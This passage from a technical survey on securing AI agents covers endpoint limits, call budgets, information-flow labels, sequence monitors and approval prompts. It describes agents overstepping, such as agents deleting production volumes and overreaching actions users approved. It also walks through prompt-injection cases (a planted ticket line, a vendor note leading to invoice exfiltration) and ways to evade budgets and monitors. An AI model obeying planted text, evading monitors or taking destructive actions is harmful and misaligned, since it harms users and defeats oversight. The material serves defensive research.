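In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a broader inventory that also records an agent's credentials, memory, approval steps and logs. They completed it for 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. They treat this combination as a reason to review an agent earlier, not as a finding that it is unsafe. Their software detected all 33 test changes they made to the inventories. But because it compares declared inventories, it can't detect a change that nobody recorded, such as an edit to someone else's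 online collection.

### Endpoints that limit a wrong call

Some limits work best at the service that carries out the call, because they still apply when a token is too broad and the wrong tool is available. A service can make deletion reversible by hiding the object and removing it after a delay. Railway now does this for 48 hours after an API call deletes a volume. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and somebody discovers it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the volume can no longer be recovered under a 48-hour delay. The agent's token also must not allow it to shorten the delay or permanently delete hidden objects. Keeping deleted data takes up storage and conflicts with requests to erase personal data immediately, so a company may need a separate way to handle those requests that agents can't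 use.

A delay can also give some protection against leaks. If the system holds outgoing email for ten minutes, a user can cancel a message that contains the wrong file. This helps only if somebody checks the outbox, and the delay makes the agent less useful for urgent replies.

Backups need a separate credential. The agent's own token might let it add a backup, but should not let it overwrite or delete one, as the token at PocketOS did. Even with protected backups, a company that makes a copy every six hours can lose up to six hours of work.

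A confirmation prompt should identify the exact object affected. A generic request to approve a deletion might not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent apparently thought the volume belonged to the test environment. The prompt should show the volume's name, its environment and when its data last changed, all taken from the service's records rather than the model's description.

An MCP server can interrupt a call to request such a confirmation. Before July 2026, this required a connection that stayed open while the user decided, which was awkward for servers that keep no record between requests. Now the server returns its question as a reply, and the client sends the original call again with the user's answer. MCP's release announcement quotes Supabase, a database host, which plans to use this before running a query that would delete data. The server has to tie the answer to the object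 and arguments that the user saw, and accept it only once. Otherwise, an agent might obtain approval to delete one volume and use it to delete another. The client must also get the answer from a person, because a model that approves its own call adds no protection.

Ordinary code, rather than the model, can likewise make retries safe. RetryBench found that a misleading label could make a model choose the wrong idempotency key, so it is safer for the host to create the key and attach it to every attempt. The tool needs a separate field for this key because the server can't recognize a retry from MCP's request identifier alone. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, *Key Changes* requires the client to repeat the request with a new identifier. The host also has to create one key for each intended action. If the key were based only on the arguments, the server would treat two deliberate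 payments of the same amount as one.

### Call budgets

A budget limits volume directly. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls a second, each call returns 100 records, and the company takes 15 minutes to detect the problem. The exposure is

20 × 100 × 900 = 1,800,000 records

If a gateway stops the agent after 200 calls, the exposure is

200 × 100 = 20,000 records

This is one-ninetieth as much. In general, for a budget of B calls, the volume is at most n × min(rt, B), where n is the number of records per call, r the calls per second and t the seconds until detection. The agent in the example uses up its budget in ten seconds, so without a budget, the company would have to detect and stop it within ten seconds to keep exposure equally low. A rate limit is weaker, since an agent limited to one call a second would still expose 90,000 records in 15 minutes.

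The calculation depends on a fixed limit of 100 records per call. If the agent can also reach an endpoint that exports a whole table, one call can expose every record in it. A budget should therefore count records as well as calls, or the service should restrict bulk exports separately. The July revision makes calls easier to count, because web requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the body. But the tool's name doesn't show how many records the reply contains, so the gateway must also examine replies or rely on the server's limit.

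A call budget is also easy to get around by splitting the work across agents or over time. At 100 records per call, fifty agents with 200 calls each can read a million records, and one agent whose budget resets every hour can read 480,000 a day. Counting all calls against the user and the dataset, rather than the session, prevents both. But one runaway agent can then use up the shared budget and stop everyone else's work.

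The right budget depends on the task. A company could use its logs to set the budget just above what 99% of legitimate tasks use, but about one legitimate task in 100 would then stop until somebody raised the limit. Stopping a task partway can also do damage. If an agent has updated 200 of 350 prices when its budget runs out, the shop may have an inconsistent price list. For tasks that write data, it is safer to check before the first call that the budget covers the whole task.

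### Harm inside a narrow scope

None of these limits prevents a harmful chain of calls that stays within them. Suppose the shop gives its agent a token that only permits reading the support mailbox and replying to messages. The token is narrow by most standards, but it satisfies the whole leak condition. A stranger can send a message that instructs the agent to include another customer's address in its reply. The agent needs only one search and one reply, so a budget of 200 calls wouldn't stop the leak, and a backup wouldn't undo it. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job.

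Narrower limits on objects can still help. If the token covers only the conversation the agent is answering and the sender's own orders, the agent can't use it to disclose another customer's address. This works for many support questions, although the company has to issue a new token for each conversation and verify that the sender owns the account. It fails when a good answer depends on confidential material, such as internal notes about a faulty product. The agent then has to read the notes and reply to the sender within the same task, and the token doesn't record whether the notes shaped the reply or whether a stranger's instructions led the agent to open them.

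## Controls on data flow and call order

Some controls record what an agent has read, and others evaluate its tools as a set. Both can stop a harmful chain of calls even when each call is individually permitted. They also block some harmless work, and someone has to write the rules they depend on.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on to whatever a program derives from it. The method dates from the 1970s, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. They use two kinds of label. A trust label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a secrecy label lists the people who may read it. When an agent derives a text z from two texts x and y, the labels combine as follows:

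z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers of z = readers of x ∩ readers of y

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A model could use anything in its context when it writes the next call, so a cautious system gives each call the combined label of the whole context.

A program outside the model, such as a gateway that all calls pass through, checks the labels before each call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the agent chose it while its context was trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead if it meets the same condition or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

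### A support ticket and a refused post

Suppose Priya asks the shop's agent to answer ticket 512 on the public help forum. The ticket, from a stranger, asks about a kettle that keeps blowing a fuse. It also contains a line telling the agent to quote the product's internal notes, which only support staff may read.

| Step | Trust label of the new text | Who may read the new text | Context afterwards |
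|---|---|---|---|
| Priya makes her request | Trusted | Everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| The agent reads the ticket | Untrusted | Everyone | Untrusted, everyone |
| The agent reads the internal notes | Trusted | Support staff | Untrusted, support staff |
| The agent tries to post a reply | Untrusted | Support staff | The gateway refuses the call |

The post breaks both rules, because the context is untrusted and the public is not allowed to read the notes. The gateway would have allowed the post if the agent had answered using only the ticket, which anyone can read. It would also have allowed the post if Priya had asked the agent to publish the notes and the agent had read no outside text, because the disclosure would then have been deliberate.

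The gateway doesn't search for planted instructions, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording them. For the same reason, it would refuse a reply to an honest ticket once the agent had opened the notes, even if the reply only told the customer to stop using the kettle. The label reflects everything the agent might have used, which is often much more than it actually used.

### Labels on MCP tools

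SAMOS brings this method to MCP through a gateway between the host and its servers (Ntousakis, 2026, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, master's thesis, Brown University). It labels tools to avoid labelling every record. Each tool has a high or low label for the secrecy of what it reads and another for the secrecy of the places it writes to. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files, environment variables, programs and software libraries that the tool may use. The gateway also keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

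Ntousakis tests the design on the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated with GitHub's server. The agent reads the public issue, which gives the session a low label. When the planted instructions lead it to a private repository, SAMOS refuses the read. The gateway in the kettle example would have allowed that read and refused the later public post. Refusing the read keeps the private data out of the context, but it also stops a developer from having the agent fix a publicly reported bug in private code.

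SAMOS in effect treats public text as untrusted and private text as safe. That works for GitHub issues but not for a mailbox, which is private but contains messages from strangers. A single tool can also read both public and private repositories, so its developer has to split it in two or make it return a label with each file. Ntousakis says the main limitations are the manual labelling and the coarse two-level scale. The thesis reports no task completion rates, attack counts or running costs beyond the one case.

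The gateway also has to identify which calls belong together. SAMOS relies on sessions that begin when a client connects to a server, but MCP dropped its own sessions in July 2026. Under the current protocol, the host would probably have to add a conversation identifier to each request.

### Planning without reading untrusted text

A refused call can leave a task unfinished. CaMeL and FIDES reduce refusals by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the calls.

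CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each call. For Priya's request, the plan might be to read ticket 512, have the quarantined model draft an answer, and post the draft. The stranger's text can still influence the draft, but it can't add a step that opens the internal notes, because the plan already exists when the quarantined model reads the ticket.

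This makes CaMeL less flexible. Kolluri and colleagues point out that its plan can't depend on what the tools return, so it handles requests like "do whatever the ticket requires" poorly. Because the plan is a program, the privileged model must also know the format of each tool's reply before it can write code to process it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports reasonable results only after these formats were added to the tool descriptions.

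Costa and colleagues' FIDES system stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have an isolated second model answer a question about it, or, when it has to, open it, which makes the context untrusted from then on. FIDES can also limit the isolated model to a fixed set of answers. If Priya wants a refund only for customers who report damage, a yes or no is enough. That answer can't carry planted instructions, though a customer can still get a yes by lying.

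### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted instructions. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. The team excluded cases in which planted text only changed the wording of an answer, which the rules don't forbid. The rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so FIDES's main benefit is that it usually completes more tasks under the same rules.

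| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The middle row supports the common objection to information-flow control that labels spread until useful work stops. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the rules forbid payments after it reads the file. FIDES recovers some of these losses but does worse in travel, where the rules already permit most of the tools and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models can therefore prevent some of the failures, but not those caused by the rules.

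Reports differ on how much useful work CaMeL can do while enforcing its rules. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In the tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), however, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its rules on, about half as many as the researchers' own system. Those researchers were promoting a competing design, and some of the difference may come from which rules were switched on.

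Some of the lost tasks are arguably ones an agent should not complete unsupervised. TypeGuard, a similar system, completed 8 of 21 Slack tasks under its rules, down from 15. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes TypeGuard's developers as observing that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. Costa and colleagues give no comparable total for FIDES but note that each question to the isolated model adds time and tokens.

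More precise labels could allow some tasks that would otherwise be blocked. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs a call drew on and keeps only their labels. Under a rule like the one in FIDES, it let through none of 34 attack calls, but with so small a sample, the true success rate for attacks could still be about 8%. The estimate can be wrong, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

FIDES seems to have plenty of room for more precision. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that it flagged 94 of 140 test cases in which no data had spread from the source to the sensitive call. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data affected which action the agent took without being copied into the call. These figures come from researchers comparing FIDES with their own tool, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge the second weakness. For example, if an agent reads a private file and then opens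 one of two public pages depending on its contents, anyone who can see which page it opened learns something about the file.

### Wrong labels, honest mistakes and hostile users

Somebody has to supply the labels and rules, and the published tests make this look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It could mark everything an outsider might have touched, but then more tasks would fail. Secrecy labels are uncertain too. The team treated an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, although somebody may have shared the message more widely.

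Deletion is another gap, because a rule about who may read data doesn't stop the agent from deleting it. The trust rule helps if a stranger's text led to the deletion, but not if the agent simply made a mistake. At PocketOS, the agent had apparently read only the company's own files, so the rule would have treated its context as trusted and allowed the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, not against a model's errors.

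Labels don't protect against a hostile user either, because FIDES and CaMeL both treat the user as trustworthy. In STAC's patent example, every request that led to the loss of the last copy would carry a trusted label. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could also check conditions on the whole series of calls, though they did not test this. A rule against deleting the last copy of a file would stop that attack and the same mistake by an honest user, but the system would have to identify which files are copies of one another.

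Few researchers have tested these systems with attacks adapted to them. Costa and colleagues used one fixed form of attack. This matters less than it would for a prompt-based defence, because a rule about labels holds however the attacker words the text. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attacks bypassed a dozen defences that lack such guarantees, including trained models and classifiers. An attacker would probably look for mislabelled data or a tool description they can edit, since FIDES and CaMeL trust tool descriptions.

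### Checks before a session starts

A host can also check a set of tools before the agent runs, by computing the closure or searching for listed combinations. The user can then leave out a connector before any data is at risk, and the agent needs no changes. But such a check can produce many false alarms, as SkillReact did.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a version simple enough to apply by hand. An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

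- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains that if a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, for example with human approval. Meta's example, an assistant that reads and answers email, needs all three. The rule resembles the leak condition, but its third property also includes changing state, so it covers planted instructions to delete something.

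The Rule of Two doesn't cover accidents. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) marks every pair of properties as safe, yet the agents at Replit and PocketOS needed only access to a sensitive system and the power to change it to cause damage. The rule is meant to limit prompt injection, so the omission isn't a mistake, but an architect who took "safe" literally would overlook the risk of accidents.

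Considering only one session at a time leaves another gap. Suppose an agent that reads web pages saves a stranger's text in a shared document. A second agent, with access to private data and outgoing mail, later reads that document and treats it as the company's own material. Each session seems to have only two of the three properties, but the stranger's text gives the second session all three. To prevent this, the document would have to keep its untrusted label between sessions.

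In the kettle example, Priya's agent can read tickets, read internal notes and post replies, so the Rule of Two requires supervision for every ticket. A gateway with labels intervenes only when the agent has opened the notes, which may be rare. The Rule of Two is simpler and needs no tracking while the agent runs, so a small company may reasonably prefer it.

### Scoring a series of calls

Sequence monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in the agent's actions so far. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a monitor that sits between an MCP client and its servers. It turns each call into 20 numbers describing the type of tool, how sensitive the arguments are, whether data crosses between servers, the timing, and warning signs in the output. It uses these to estimate which of six stages an attack has reached: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement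 to other systems, or exfiltration.

It makes this estimate with a hidden Markov model, which infers a series of unseen states from observations. For a series of stages s and observations v, the model multiplies the probability of each change of stage by the probability of each observation at that stage:

score = P(s₁) × P(v₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(v₂ | s₂) × …

Suppose reading a configuration file has a probability of 0.3 at the trust-building stage and 0.2 at the escalation stage. On its own, the call looks slightly more like trust building. But if the previous call was an injection, the model might set the probability of moving to escalation at 0.5 and of returning to trust building at 0.05. The scores for this step are then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for escalation and 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 for trust building, so the monitor labels the call as escalation.

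Five rules then examine the last ten calls. One blocks a network call that carries data the agent read at a late stage, up to five calls earlier. Another warns when the estimated attack stage jumps ahead by two or more.

ChainWatch has no detection or false-alarm figures because Narayan and colleagues have not built it. They call it a design specification and trace five known or illustrative attacks through it by hand, using feature values they chose. Some of the traces don't follow the stated rules. In the bank-fraud scenario, the blocking rule fires although the two reads happen at the first and second of the six stages. In the WhatsApp scenario, a stage jump produces a critical alert, although the rule should only give a warning. An attacker who knew the settings could also put enough harmless calls between the read and the send to stay outside the five-call limit, but Narayan and colleagues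 assume that attackers won't know them.

They also claim that a review of MCP security literature up to April 2026 found no published defence against such chains. This is too strong as a general claim, though it may be true of tested defences built specifically for MCP. FIDES, published in 2025, can stop a chain by tracking data across calls, and Costa and colleagues cite 2024 work on rules over an agent's series of actions. STAC, which Narayan and colleagues cite for the threat, also tests defences against it. Even within MCP, Ntousakis and others proposed security labels for tools in July 2025. ChainWatch's own references include a January 2026 paper whose title describes detecting attack patterns over time in agent workflows.

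### A monitor with measured results

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that uses the history of the data instead of attack stages. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted. The monitor records which data went into each file, so it can compare the attachment with the user's restriction.

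It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps. This is direct evidence that checking each call on its own misses most of these chains. When it also blocked calls, the number of attack runs that ended in harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With blocking, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

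The false-alarm rate of about 4% would be a problem in practice. Half of the actions in the test were harmful, but if only one in 1,000 were, the monitor would raise about 47 false alarms for every harmful action it caught. Hossain and colleagues also tried attacks prepared to evade the monitor, which lowered its detection of multi-step violations from 69 to 60 of 80 and doubled harmful runs from 6 to 12. These attacks did not change in response to the monitor's decisions, so a persistent attacker might do better. When some of the records were missing, detection fell to 51 of 80.

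### What an approval prompt hides

Many products rely on a person to approve important calls, but the approval prompt usually describes only the next call. Someone asked to approve sending `report.csv` to the auditor can't tell from the prompt that the file contains raw invoices.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people decide with more information. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The other two also included the user's original restriction and the full history. One listed the history in time order, while the other connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

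| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Restriction and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the information. Stating the combined effect added a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so this gain may not be real. When a violation passed through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fuller prompts. A summary also adds a risk, which the study did not test, that people will trust it when it is wrong.

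### Approving a whole plan

If a person had to approve the plan in advance, they would see the whole chain of calls before any of them ran. In the password-reset example, the full plan would look much more alarming than any of its three calls alone. CaMeL suits this approach fairly well because it writes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. An ordinary agent chooses its calls as it goes, so its plan is only a prediction, and any change to it would need a new approval. Even an accurate plan may not reveal the problem, because "Create a report and send it to the auditor" describes both the harmless and the harmful version of the invoice task.

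The approval also has to apply to exactly what the agent then does. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that binds each approval to the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the document. Before making the call, a separate program checks the request against the approval and rejects any change. For a whole plan, the program would have to make this check at every step, and some arguments would not exist yet when the person approved the plan.

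No study seems to have compared approval of whole plans with approval of single calls. Kolluri and colleagues come closest with their agent Prudentia, which can ask its user to vouch for untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. Labels alone lowered this to 32.4, and FIDES lowered it to 18.8. Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than the ordinary agent. These counts assume that people always decide correctly. If the user overlooks a planted line in the email, the agent can act on it without asking again.

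Another form of advance approval, writing rules for an agent beforehand, worked less well than approving its calls one at a time in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In the initial sample of 94 people, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. The group that wrote rules had only 16 people, and a rule is not the same as a plan, but people apparently find it hard to anticipate what an agent will do. Approving single calls was also unreliable, since participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%).

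### Approval fatigue

People may decide less carefully as they see more prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. Some users had turned approval off to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A host that asks less often because it treats repeated approval as a sign of trust may therefore be responding to fatigue.

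*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The evidence is still mostly reports and interviews, which can't show how quickly people's judgement declines. An experiment that compared people's errors at their tenth and hundredth approval prompts would be more informative, particularly if harmful requests were as rare as they are in ordinary work.

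Users who see fewer approval prompts may still oversee their agents. The *Singapore Consensus* also cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more calls automatically but interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works when a task goes wrong gradually and somebody is watching, but it would hardly have helped at PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage.
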